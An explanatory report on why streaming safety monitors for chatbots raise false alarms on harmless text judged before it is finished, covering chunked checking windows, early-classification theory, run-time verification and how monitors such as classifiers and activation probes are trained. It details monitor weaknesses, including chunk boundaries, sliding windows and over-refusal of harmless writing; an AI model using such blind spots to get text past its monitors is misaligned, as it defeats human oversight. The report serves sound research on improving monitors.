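# False Alarms on Harmless Text Judged Before It Is Finished

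## How unfinished text comes to be judged

Companies that run AI chatbots usually add a second program, called a monitor, alongside the model that writes the answers. The monitor compares text with a safety policy and can have the text stopped. Many monitors work while the model is still writing, so they judge a prefix, which is the part of a text from its first word to some point before its end. A text is harmless if the policy would allow it when the monitor reads it whole, and any flag on a harmless text is a false alarm. Monitors that judge prefixes sometimes flag a prefix of a harmless text.

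Suppose a user types "Write the next page, and keep it tense," and the answer runs:

> I know which train you take on Thursdays. By the time you read this, I will be waiting on the platform. Inspector Marlow put the letter down and turned the envelope over, looking for a postmark. "Same typewriter as the last one," she said, and asked the sergeant to put the kettle on.

After the first sentence, a monitor can tell only that one person knows another's habits, and the next line could arrange a birthday surprise. The second sentence makes the text a message to someone whose movements the sender has been watching. No narrator or quotation mark suggests that the message isn't real, and it fits a policy against threats well. The third sentence mentions a police rank and shows that the "I" is the author of a letter someone else is reading, though this could still be a newspaper's account of a real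 case. The typewriter and the kettle make it clearly a scene from a crime novel, even though the first two sentences have not changed. A flag after the second sentence would have been reasonable but wrong, and the sentences that prove it wrong would never have been written.

### Why text arrives in pieces

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could add, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write this as $y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where the token at step $t$ comes from a probability distribution that depends on the request $x$ and on all the tokens before it. So when the letter ends, the model has not yet written anything about Inspector Marlow, and the same two sentences could just as well lead to a signature. A prefix has many possible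 continuations, which are the texts that could follow it.

A service could wait for the last token before judging an answer. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, says that by default the whole answer is sent once the model finishes. The guide offers streaming, which sends each piece as the model produces it, because long answers take time. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes software for attaching monitors to models, and its *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The slowest requests took 0.93 and 7.42 seconds, respectively. The sample is small, and the streaming runs used a setting that shows text before the monitor has checked it, so the 0.55 seconds include no wait for a check on the answer.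 Even so, streaming almost certainly shortens the wait for the first token, and the gap should widen with longer answers.

### The request, the partial answer and the finished answer

A monitor can read the request before the model writes anything. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that a request is complete when the monitor sees it, whereas a monitor has to judge a streamed answer from fragments. But a request may give little indication of what the model will write. For example, "Write the next page, and keep it tense" contains nothing to flag, but it also doesn't show that the page is from a novel.

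A monitor can also wait for the finished answer, and then it has all four sentences. OpenAI lets developers request safety scores with an answer, but notes that in streaming these scores arrive only once the full output is available. By then the user may have read everything. Kavumba and colleagues describe the resulting choice between holding the answer back until the check is done, which delays the user, and showing it unchecked, which means harmful text may be on the screen for a while.

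Judging the partial answer avoids that choice, and the checks can be more or less frequent. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Yu and colleagues describe the extremes as a single check at the end and $T$ checks, one per token. Their own monitor checks at the end of each sentence. *FreoStream* (2026) describes a token-by-token version in which every token gets a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a single "unsafe" ends the answer. If the text is harmless, each additional check is another chance to flag it by mistake. Checking the crime scene after each sentence creates four such chances, while checking only the finished text creates one.

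Monitors also differ in how much they see at each check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, replaces monitors that examined answers in isolation with ones that read them together with the conversation. If the user had asked for "the next page of my detective novel", the newer kind of monitor would have seen the frame, the words that tell a reader what a passage is for, before the answer began. A monitor that reads only the answer would still have seen a threat without that frame.

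A monitor can also miss the beginning of a text. Under the default settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it receives 200 tokens at a time plus the last 50 from the previous chunk, so its second check covers tokens 151 to 400. Strictly speaking, this window is no longer a prefix. It excludes an opening chapter heading or a line saying that what follows is a survivor's testimony. A harmless text can therefore be misjudged because the context that explains it has already left the window, as well as because that context has not yet appeared.

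Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, observe that some products take a monitor trained on complete texts and feed it unfinished ones as if they were complete. They blame this mismatch for stopping harmful answers late. It could also cause false alarms on harmless answers, because the first two sentences about the train, read as a complete text, are an anonymous threat.

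### Speed against safety, speed against context

Vendors acknowledge the drawbacks of streaming. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, which documents a set of monitoring tools, calls the non-streaming mode "safe" and the streaming mode "Fast but Less Safe". In the streaming mode, the checks on the request run first. The user then sees the answer while it is still being checked, so text that breaks the policy may appear briefly before the checks catch it. OpenAI recommends streaming for low-risk applications where delay matters, and the slower non-streaming mode where compliance is critical. Its developer guide also warns that "partial completions may be more difficult to evaluate".

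NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give better context for some checks, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but may miss violations that span chunks. A separate setting controls whether the user receives a chunk before or after it is checked.

Of these two settings, only more context could help a harmless text. Checking before showing protects the reader from harmful material, but it gives the monitor no more text to judge by, so the crime scene is as likely to set off a false alarm as before. Both companies describe the drawback of streaming mainly as harmful text that slips through, and NVIDIA likewise warns of missed violations in its advice on chunk size. *FreoStream* lists the opposite problem, over-refusal, or the withholding of a harmless answer, as one of two major limitations of streaming monitors.

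### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to flagged text is to stop the stream. NVIDIA's software ends it with an error message, and under the default setting the user keeps whatever has already arrived. In this example, the user would have the threatening letter but not the inspector. Anthropic's Claude models end a flagged answer with a "refusal" marker. The company's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the exchange that triggered the refusal, or to clear the conversation, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals.

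A service can also delete text it has already shown. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square, it began to write an account of the 1989 massacre, then erased it and displayed a stock apology. That was political censorship rather than a safety policy, but the user sees the same thing happen. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an optional mode on the company's Azure service in which text appears at once and the filter runs behind it. The warning may come about 1,000 characters after the offending passage, and Microsoft advises developers to build their own means of removing text from the screen. The whole crime scene is shorter than that, so a reader could finish it before a flag on the second sentence arrived.

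Holding text back avoids such reversals. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, bases a monitor on the fact that a service cannot recall text once it has sent it. Microsoft's default mode collects text in a buffer and releases each portion after a check. Yu and colleagues keep the delay to about a sentence by letting the monitor check one sentence while the model writes the next into a hidden buffer. The model may therefore already be writing about Inspector Marlow while the monitor decides about the threat, but the monitor does not read that text for this decision.

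Finally, a service can pass the request to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can set this up. If a streamed answer is flagged partway through, the second model continues from the text so far. If the answer was not streaming, the second model starts again from the beginning. Unlike stopping or deleting the text, a handover may still give the novelist a finished page, if the second model's own safeguards allow it.

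### Where the reassuring part comes late

Four kinds of harmless writing tend to put the alarming part first.

Violent fiction often opens in the middle of a threat or a fight, in the voice of the attacker. A narrator, a second speaker or the aftermath comes later and shows that nobody real is in danger.

A security lesson usually shows how an attack works before it explains the defence. Its purpose becomes clear when the reader reaches the corrected code or a note that the target is a practice machine.

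Histories of atrocity quote the perpetrators' orders and propaganda. The attribution, the victims' testimony and the historian's judgement may not appear until the quotation ends.

Text on medical toxicology has to cover the poison, the dose and the effect on the body first, so the antidote and the instructions for treating the patient come at the end.

Context given late in a text does not make everything before it acceptable. Working attack code can still be used, whatever the closing paragraph says about defence, and a policy may forbid such code in any setting. In this report, "harmless" means harmless under the policy in force.

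### Three errors that look alike

Most false alarms look the same to the user, who sees either no answer or one that breaks off. They have different causes, however, and need different fixes.

Sometimes the monitor flags the request before the model has written anything. A novelist who asks for "a stalker's letter for chapter nine" may get nothing because the word "stalker" triggered the flag. This check can't avoid the error by waiting for more of the answer, since none exists yet. The monitor would have to judge requests more accurately, or the service would have to let the model begin.

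In the example of the letter and the inspector, the monitor wrongly flags a prefix because it judges before reading the rest of the text, which would correct the error. Yu and colleagues write $d_i = 1$ when the monitor blocks at the $i$-th sentence and $d_i = 0$ when it lets the text through. Here $d_2 = 1$, but a check on all four sentences would give $d_4 = 0$.

Frost shows the same problem on a small scale, with a monitor that uses no language model. A rule that looks for the whole word "cat" matches when the text so far ends in "cat", but no longer matches if the next letter is an "s". Frost's monitor is designed to act on the text it has, even when one more letter would undo the match. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the monitor having poor judgement, since even a rule that a computer applies perfectly can give one answer on a prefix and another on the longer text.

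The monitor may instead read all four sentences and still flag them, so that $d_4 = 1$. It may react to threatening words regardless of context, or its developers may have drawn the line between harmful and harmless text in the wrong place. A service that delayed every check until the end would still make this error, but it would block the scene later.

Records of stopped answers often don't show which of these errors occurred. Anthropic's refusal marker helps a little, since an empty answer suggests that the request triggered the stop, and a partial one suggests that something the model wrote did. But once a service has stopped a text at the second sentence, nobody knows how the monitor would have judged it at the fourth. To find out, researchers have to run the monitor twice on finished harmless texts, once piece by piece and once whole. Yu and colleagues report how many harmless answers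 were flagged at any prefix, but that count includes answers the same monitor would also have flagged at the end. Only the difference between that count and the count for whole answers is due to judging early.

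## What theory says about judging a text from its beginning

Two fields of computer science dealt with unfinished sequences long before chatbots streamed their answers. Researchers in early classification try to label a time series (a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace or the sound of a spoken word) before all of it has arrived. Researchers in run-time verification check what a program has done so far against a rule about what it may do. Both fields help answer whether a better monitor could avoid all false alarms on prefixes, or whether some are unavoidable when a text is judged early.

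### The case against early classification

Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, doubt that any of the dozens of published methods for early classification could work outside the laboratory. They blame the way researchers set up the problem more than the algorithms. In the usual test data, every example has the same length and starts at the same point, so a system that has to tell "cat" from "dog" is tested only on those two words. Outside the laboratory, it would have to process sentences like "It was said that Cathy's dogmatic catechism dogmatized catholic doggery". Six words in that sentence begin with "cat" or "dog", and each would set off a false alarm.

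Wu and colleagues call this the prefix problem. The pattern that a system looks for may also begin something longer and harmless, as "cat" begins "catalog" and "cattle". They count 88 English words that begin with "gun" and 26 that begin with "point". The crime scene with the Thursday train has the same problem, because its opening closely matches what a monitor has learned about threats.

A system could withdraw its alarm when the rest of "cattle" arrives. Wu and colleagues reply that an early alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it at once, and that a system that waits to be sure is doing ordinary classification.

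The inclusion problem arises when part of a pattern is also common on its own. Suppose a system has to tell "lightweight" from "paperweight". The last 54 per cent of the two recordings is identical, so the system learns to decide on "light" or "paper" and does very well after hearing 10 to 20 per cent of the word. It then raises false alarms when somebody mentions the morning light or a paper cut. Short everyday words turn up far more often than the long ones that contain them, so false alarms could easily outnumber true ones. In writing, a plan to poison someone might name a drug and the dangerous amount, and a monitor that learned to react to those details could also flag a leaflet for parents about the medicine cabinet that includes them.

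The homophone problem arises when two events with different meanings produce the same signal. A system built to detect the spoken word "flower" will react to a verse of Leviticus about an offering of "fine flour". To see whether this happens outside speech, Wu and colleagues used GunPoint, a popular dataset that tracks an actor's hand as it either draws a gun or points a finger. They took two of its recordings and looked for similar stretches in an hour of eye movements, eight hours of insect behaviour and a long series of random steps. All three contained stretches that matched a GunPoint recording more closely than another recording of the same gesture did.

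A harmless text and a harmful one can match word for word. An actor might ask for an audition speech in the voice of a stalker and receive a monologue with no narrator or inspector to show that it is fiction. Somebody who wanted to frighten a neighbour could send the same words. The two cases can be told apart only by the request or by what the user does next.

The three problems lead to two kinds of error. Shared openings add to the excess false-alarm rate, which is the part due to judging early, because reading further resolves them. A reader who reaches the inspector, for example, knows that the letter is fiction. Homophones and many inclusions also raise the false-alarm rate on full texts. If the monitor is given only the answer, more text doesn't help with a homophone like the audition speech. It may help with an inclusion like the leaflet, but a monitor that reacts to the dose regardless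 of context will flag the finished leaflet too.

Wu and colleagues also tested a published early classifier on GunPoint recordings that they had placed between long stretches of random data. It raised thousands of false alarms for every true one. To judge whether a system could afford that, they imagine a chemical plant where cleaning up after an accident costs $1,000 and acting on a warning costs $200. They put the break-even point at one true alarm for every five false ones. On their figures it should be one for every four, since acting on six alarms would cost $1,200 and save only $1,000. The classifier raised far too many false alarms to break even under either ratio.

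### The case for acting on part of the evidence

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, argue that the examples with words distort the problem. They define early classification as a task in which a label belongs to an entire series with a beginning and an end, and no single local pattern has to define the class. On this view, "cat" and "cattle" are separate series with their own labels, and a classifier trained on both will wait for more than the first syllable because it doesn't distinguish them. They also think the critics picked examples that suited their existing beliefs.

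They also argue that acting early can be worth the errors it causes. An animal that waits until a leopard is in full view is likely to be killed, but if it runs at every rustle it wastes energy. How long to wait depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do. Wu and colleagues had mocked a heart monitor that would warn a doctor 0.18 seconds sooner. Achenchabe and colleagues accept that hurrying makes no sense in that case, because the delay does almost no harm. But half an hour can be critical for a power company that has to start up its plants before a peak in demand.

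A system can also calculate when to decide. Let $E(t)$ be the expected cost of a wrong label if the system decides at time $t$, and $D(t)$ the cost of having waited that long. The best moment is the one that minimises

$$E(t) + D(t).$$

$E$ usually falls as more of the series arrives, while $D$ rises. Achenchabe and colleagues describe a method that trains a separate classifier for each prefix length and sorts the training series into groups. It assigns each new series to a group, uses that group to estimate the total cost at each remaining step, and decides now only if the estimated cost of waiting is higher.

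The same calculation applies to a text. Suppose ten detective scenes open like the train letter for every real threat that does. Stopping all eleven prevents one threat and ruins ten scenes, which is worthwhile only if showing a real threat is more than ten times as bad as interrupting a novelist. A service might reasonably decide that this is true of instructions for making a weapon but not of a nasty letter. A false alarm can therefore result from a sensible decision, even though it is still an error about that particular text.

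### Which points survive for text

The reply is right that a whole answer can have a label. A chatbot's answer has a beginning and an end, and the policy applies to the finished text. The random data that Wu and colleagues put between their recordings has no obvious counterpart in a single answer. The objection still applies to a monitor that reads a sliding window, because its input includes fragments from the middle of a text.

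They also object to rescaling each series by its own average and spread, which nobody can know until the series is complete. When they shifted the GunPoint recordings slightly up or down, one method's accuracy fell from 95.3 to 58.7 per cent. This objection doesn't apply to text, which needs no such rescaling.

The prefix problem carries over, and so does the remedy of waiting, provided that the monitor's training rewards it for waiting when harmful and harmless texts share an opening. While the monitor waits, however, the service must either show unchecked text or delay the user.

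It is also hard to know in advance how much of a text to read before judging it. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Approaches and Applications of Early Classification of Time Series*, describe methods that learn a minimum prediction length, the shortest prefix at which a classifier's labels become stable enough to use. This suits heartbeats, which all last about the same time. In fiction, the detail that shows the text is harmless, such as an inspector's arrival, may come in the third sentence or the third chapter.

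Achenchabe and colleagues leave open how to handle decisions that a system can later correct. This question matters a great deal here because a classifier that mislabels a heartbeat can revise the label after receiving the rest of the heartbeat, but a monitor that stops an answer cannot revise its decision in this way.

Wu and colleagues' criticism does not extend to tasks that only involve counting completed events. Their example is a local ordinance that requires a farmer to cull any chicken that takes more than 40 dust baths in a day. A chicken that has taken 41 by noon has exceeded the limit, whatever it does in the afternoon. This exemption suggests a different approach, because some rules about text can also be broken partway through, regardless of what follows.

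### Prefixes that no continuation can redeem

In run-time verification, a rule divides all possible runs of a program into allowed and forbidden ones. A streamed answer fits this scheme if each token counts as one action of the program. Let $P$ be the set of allowed texts. A prefix $u$ is bad if

$$uv \notin P \quad \text{for every continuation } v,$$

where $uv$ means $u$ followed by $v$, and $v$ may be empty. In other words, nothing that the model could still write would make the text acceptable. A prefix is good if every continuation leaves it acceptable.

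*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses a three-verdict logic built on these definitions. The verdict is "true" for a good prefix, "false" for a bad one and "?" for any other. The paper considers programs that run forever, but texts end, so the four verdicts that *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) uses for business processes fit better. They split "?" in two, according to whether the run would be acceptable if it ended now.

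| Verdict | If the text ended here | If the text goes on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Allowed | Stays allowed | The text must contain a warning, and it already does |
| Temporarily true | Allowed | May become forbidden | The crime scene after its first sentence |
| Temporarily false | Forbidden | May become allowed | The crime scene after its second sentence |
| False | Forbidden | Stays forbidden | The text must not contain a certain string, and it already does |

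For the rule "must not contain this string", a prefix can be enough to prove a violation. If $u$ contains the string, then so does $uv$, because adding text at the end removes nothing. De Giacomo and colleagues give a similar rule, under which a clerk may close an order at most once. A second closing breaks the rule permanently, so the verdict is never "temporarily false". It is also never "true" before the end, since the clerk could still close the order again. Similarly, a monitor that looks for a banned string can report a violation early but can't confirm that the text is free of the string until the last token.

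The rule "must not be harmful as a whole" is usually different. A policy against threats would forbid the crime scene if it ended after the second sentence, but it allows the complete scene. The prefix isn't bad, because it has an acceptable continuation, and a perfect monitor would return "temporarily false". A monitor that stops only bad prefixes would never raise a false alarm, but it would let a real threat run to the end, since a later sentence could still introduce an inspector and make the text acceptable.

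A text or program run can repeatedly break and then satisfy some rules as it continues. Amjad and colleagues use the example that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. No prefix of an endless run can show whether this rule holds, because the program can always acknowledge the open requests and then make another. A policy that every quotation from a perpetrator must have an attribution works the same way in a history book. Each new quotation breaks the policy until the historian names the speaker, so compliance can be judged only at the end of the book.

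Later text cannot repair every harm. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) point out in *Edit Automata* that once a program has accessed a restricted file, it cannot "un-access" it. Working attack code is similar, because readers can use it whatever text follows. A threat in a novel can be repaired, because later text, such as the inspector's appearance, can show that the words are part of a story. A policy based on what readers could do with a passage will therefore have more bad prefixes, meaning beginnings that no later text can make acceptable, than one based on what the passage means. Many real policies probably consider both.

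### An exact monitor for a lexical rule

Frost's monitor, in which "cat" matches until an "s" arrives, checks unfinished text against purely lexical rules. Each rule combines two character patterns, and a text breaks the rule when both have matched somewhere in it. The monitor records how much of each pattern has matched, so it can check a new chunk without rereading the earlier text.

Frost, who founded the company that develops the system, proves that this monitor withholds exactly the same chunk as a reference program that rereads the whole text each time, however the text is divided. In tests, the two agreed in all 101,653 cases with the company's own rules and in all 100,345 cases with a public set. The proof covers only a small, fixed language of patterns. It is possible because such rules concern only characters, so the monitor doesn't need to work out who is speaking or why.

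Because a later letter can undo a match, the verdict can depend on how the text is divided. In one of Frost's examples, a rule matches the separate words "color" and "shape". Once "color" has matched, the monitor blocks "shape" if it arrives as one chunk, but would let "shapes" through if that arrived as one chunk. The monitor is still exact in Frost's sense, because its verdict matches the reference program's in both cases. A rule that bans the letters "shape" wherever they occur wouldn't have this weakness.

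Frost makes no claim about how many harmful texts such rules catch or how many harmless ones they block. A harmless novel can contain both patterns, and a monitor that applies its rule correctly will then stop it.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a text

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor whose only power is to end the program it watches. Suppose that a prefix breaks the policy, but that some longer run beginning with it would be acceptable. The monitor doesn't know what comes next, and the program might end at any moment, so it has to forbid the prefix. It thereby forbids the acceptable run as well. A monitor of this kind can therefore enforce a policy exactly only if violations are permanent:

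$$u \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; uv \notin P \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is "No sending messages after reading a file." "No text that is a threat when read whole" is not a safety property, as the detective story shows.

A service can avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter policy, such as "no text may read as a threat at any point". That is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by stopping the answer. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original, but may rule out runs that the original allows, and in the extreme case rules out everything. The novelist loses the page about Inspector Marlow because the monitor can't enforce the service's published policy and enforces a stricter one instead.

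The stricter policy can be reasonable, because Schneider's assumption that a run may end at any moment holds for streamed text. The model can reach its length limit, or the user can copy two sentences and close the window. A user who leaves at that point has seen only the threatening letter.

### What a monitor can enforce by holding text back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker asked whether a monitor with more powers could do better. They required it to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves acceptable runs unchanged. In their terms, a false alarm is a failure of transparency.

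Their "edit automaton" models a monitor that can suppress and insert actions as well as stop the program. These extra powers make no difference if the monitor has to pass on each action of an acceptable run before it reads the next, and if the program could take any action at any time. Suppose a prefix $u$ breaks the policy and a continuation $v$ would repair it. The monitor must change something in $u$ if the run ends there, but must pass $u$ on unchanged if the run goes on to $uv$, and it has to choose before the run either ends or continues.

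A monitor can escape the dilemma if it is allowed to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes apples, the monitor records the action without letting it take effect. If the customer pays at once, the monitor lets both actions take effect together. Otherwise it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. They prove that a monitor can enforce any policy on finite runs by holding back every action until the run so far is acceptable, then releasing what it held. If the run never becomes acceptable again, only its longest acceptable opening part takes effect.

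In the crime scene example, such a monitor would release the first sentence and hold the second until the model had written about the inspector, then release the rest of the scene together. If the model had instead signed the letter and stopped, the user would have received only the first sentence, a harmless one about a train.

A service that checks each portion of text before showing it gains no context from holding the text back if it stops the answer as soon as a portion fails. To benefit from the theorem, the service has to let the model continue past the suspicious sentence without showing the user the new text, then judge again. Trials have measured how much this helps in practice.

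The proof depends on conditions that language monitors don't meet. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require that a computer can always decide whether a finite run is acceptable, and that producing no output at all is acceptable. A monitor that misreads the finished crime scene will suppress it however long it waits. They also warn that some actions can't be delayed. A monitor can't pretend to have sent an email and then wait for the reply, and some actions have a different effect if they happen later. The same problem arises when an AI agent writes a message to another program and needs the response before it can continue. A pause only annoys a person reading a story, but a service that held back every doubtful answer until its last sentence would no longer be streaming those answers.

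Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can safely let a bad-looking prefix through without delay in one case, when the program is guaranteed to correct the problem later. In their example, a tool has inserted commands that close every open file before the program exits, so the monitor can ignore a file that is open now. Language models come with no such guarantee by default.

### How often harmless text has a misleading opening

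These arguments depend only on which continuations are possible. A prefix is not bad if it has even one acceptable continuation, whether that continuation would follow once in a million times or nine times in ten. The result about passing on each action immediately assumes that any sequence of actions can occur, whereas a language model assigns some continuations far higher probability than others.

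The dispute over early classification doesn't supply the missing numbers either. Wu and colleagues count the words that begin with "gun", not how often people say them, and they admit that most of their examples are contrived. Their thousands of false alarms came from random data. Achenchabe and colleagues object to generalising from such cases but don't measure how common they are.

A chatbot monitor's excess false-alarm rate depends on what people ask for, how soon the model makes the purpose of a text clear, and how the monitor reacts to a doubtful sentence. Researchers therefore have to measure it on real harmless texts.

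## What monitors are trained to predict from a partial text

How a monitor reacts to a doubtful sentence depends largely on what its developers trained it to predict. Most training datasets label each finished text as harmful or harmless, but a streaming monitor has to give a score after every sentence or token. *ADTGuard* (2026), which describes one such monitor, calls this a mismatch. Developers have dealt with it mainly by copying the finished text's label to every prefix, labeling individual words, marking the point where a text first becomes unsafe, or estimating how likely a prefix is to lead to harm.

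The choice matters most when a harmful and a harmless text begin in the same way. Suppose the training data contain the letter about the Thursday train twice, once as a real threat and once as the opening of the scene with Inspector Marlow. The four methods give the letter's second sentence different targets:

| Training target | In the real threat | In the crime scene |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the finished text | Harmful | Harmless |
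| Labels for single words | Nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful | Every word harmless |
| First unsafe point | Unsafe only if the text so far reads as unsafe and nearly all sampled continuations are unsafe | Safe |
| Expected harm | Average harm of the sampled continuations | A similar average, or zero if the request counts as harmless |

### The finished text's label on every prefix

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's predecessor to the monitors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained a monitor to predict, from each prefix of an answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. The monitor produces a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the scores to reduce a quantity called binary cross-entropy:

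$$\ell(y, s) = -y \log s - (1-y)\log(1-s).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is close to zero when the score matches the label, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label. Sharma and colleagues sum this loss over every prefix of the answer, using the finished answer's label as $y$. They also add a term that keeps training the model to predict the next token.

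*Constitutional Classifiers++* points out what this does to a shared opening. Let $h$ be the share of training texts with that opening that turn out harmful. The average loss on the opening is

$$-h \log s - (1-h)\log(1-s).$$

Suppose a monitor is trained with cross-entropy loss to predict from a text's opening whether the full text is harmful. Let $s$ be its score on an opening, and let $h$ be the fraction of texts with that opening that turn harmful. The slope of the expected loss with respect to $s$ is $-h/s + (1-h)/(1-s)$, which is zero when $s = h$. If half the texts turn harmful, training therefore drives the score on the opening to 0.5, even if the opening contains nothing harmful.

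A score of 0.5 is a correct forecast for the training data but may be a poor one for a chatbot's users. Developers tend to collect many harmful texts for training because they are rare in ordinary use. If ordinary use produces ten such crime scenes for every real threat, the right forecast is 1/11, or about 0.09, but a monitor trained on equal numbers of each will still give 0.5. Copying the final label onto partial texts can therefore cause false alarms on any opening that leads to harm more often in the training data than in real use.

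Sharma and colleagues partly corrected for this by training on the highest score so far, $\max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$, instead of the current one. They reasoned that a service can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score counts against the rest of the answer.

A small calculation shows how this helps a harmless text. Suppose the shared opening has 20 tokens, all with the same score $s$. In the threat, the monitor detects the harm as soon as the opening ends. The maximum then jumps to nearly 1, so only the opening adds to the loss, by $-20\log s$. The crime scene runs for another 60 tokens with lower scores, but its maximum stays at $s$ until the end, so it adds $-80\log(1-s)$. The total loss is lowest at $s = 20/(20+80) = 0.2$. The longer the harmless text continues after the opening, the lower the best score for the opening.

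Training on the maximum can be unstable because each step adjusts only the highest token score. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the ordinary scores and moved gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

### Averaging and weighting the scores

The monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a probe, a small classifier that reads the writing model's internal activations instead of its text. For each token, it computes a logit $z_t$, which can be any real number, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The labels still describe whole exchanges, but the researchers changed the training in two ways.

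The first is to average the logits over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

If the name of a poison gets a logit of 8 and the fifteen tokens before it get $-4$ each, the name would score 0.9997 on its own, but the average logit is $-3.25$, which gives a score of 0.04. Averaging prevents false alarms that come from a single word. It helps much less with the train letter, whose two threatening sentences contain more than 20 tokens. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

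The second change is to give the tokens unequal weights in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

These are softmax weights, which are all positive and add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates it further. The researchers used $\tau = 1$.

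Suppose a harmful text has just two positions, an innocent opening with a logit of $-4$ and a harmful passage with a logit of 4. Equal weights give an average loss of 2.02, while softmax weights give only 0.02 because the opening has almost no weight. If the probe wrongly gives the opening of a harmless text a logit of 4 and the rest $-4$, equal weights again give a loss of 2.02, but softmax weights raise it to 4.02. When harmful and harmless texts share an opening, softmax weighting therefore adds very little loss if the probe scores that opening as harmless and a lot if it scores it as harmful.

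This works only if the probe can recognise the harm when it appears. If every token in a harmful text has a low score, the weights still fall on the highest-scoring tokens, and training raises their scores. Those tokens could easily be in the opening.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already used similar weights, but to combine the scores for all tokens into a single verdict on the text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) sharpens the weights in the loss only after the probe's scores have begun to differ from one token to the next, presumably because scores early in training don't reliably show where the harm is.

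The evidence that these changes reduce false alarms on harmless openings is mostly theoretical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* fixed the refusal rate at 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations and measured how many harmful answers got through. The probe let the fewest through when it had both changes. But at that setting it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

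Weighting by the highest scores may itself contribute to such errors. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) finds that streaming probes rely too heavily on isolated technical terms and so flag harmless professional writing about biology. It attributes this partly to the training data and partly to how probes combine scores, which lets a few striking tokens outweigh a harmless context. Its own probe signals harm only when it finds evidence in several parts of a text. This raised the detection rate for harmful texts by 35.55 per cent, with the false-alarm rate held at 1 per cent. Such a rule should help with an article that mentions a poison once, but it may do little for a chapter on treating overdoses, which names drugs and doses throughout.

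### Labels for single words

Li and colleagues tried to avoid copied labels by giving every word its own label. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains 12,837 harmful answers and 16,245 harmless ones, each paired with a request. They used it to train the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM).

To make the labels, a language model splits each answer into sentences and marks the harmful ones. A grammar program then marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and leaves words such as prepositions unmarked. In harmful answers to harmful requests, this procedure marks 46 per cent of the sentences and 32.8 per cent of the words.

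Li and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing which words to mark. One marked words whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to make an answer harmless by deleting words, and marked the ones it deleted. The same monitor raised false alarms on 17.4 per cent of harmless answers with the probability method, 5.6 per cent with the deletion method and 2.1 per cent with the grammar method. The labels alone can evidently change the false-alarm rate about eightfold.

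The grammar method still depends on hindsight, because the language model reads the whole answer before marking sentences. "Waiting" and "platform" could count as harmful in the real threat, while the same words stay harmless in the crime scene. The conflict over shared openings remains, but only in sentences that the language model marks.

A filtering step may also make the results look better than they would be on difficult texts. Li and colleagues kept a harmless answer only if a language model, which was told to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones, had marked none of its sentences. This filter could easily remove a crime story that opens with a threatening letter. The number of harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245, probably mainly because of the filter. Since the test set comes from the same filtered collection, SCM's low false-alarm rates apply to harmless answers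 with few alarming sentences.

Even on these easier texts, a monitor trained on whole answers does badly on prefixes. Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on complete answers and then ran them both ways. The table gives the share of harmless answers that each monitor flagged, in per cent, calculated from their results:

| Model size (parameters) | Classifier, whole answers | Same classifier, prefixes | Excess | SCM, prefixes |
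|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.20 | 12.43 | 9.23 | 3.88 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.85 | 20.81 | 18.96 | 2.09 |
| 7 billion | 6.71 | 36.82 | 30.11 | 2.28 |

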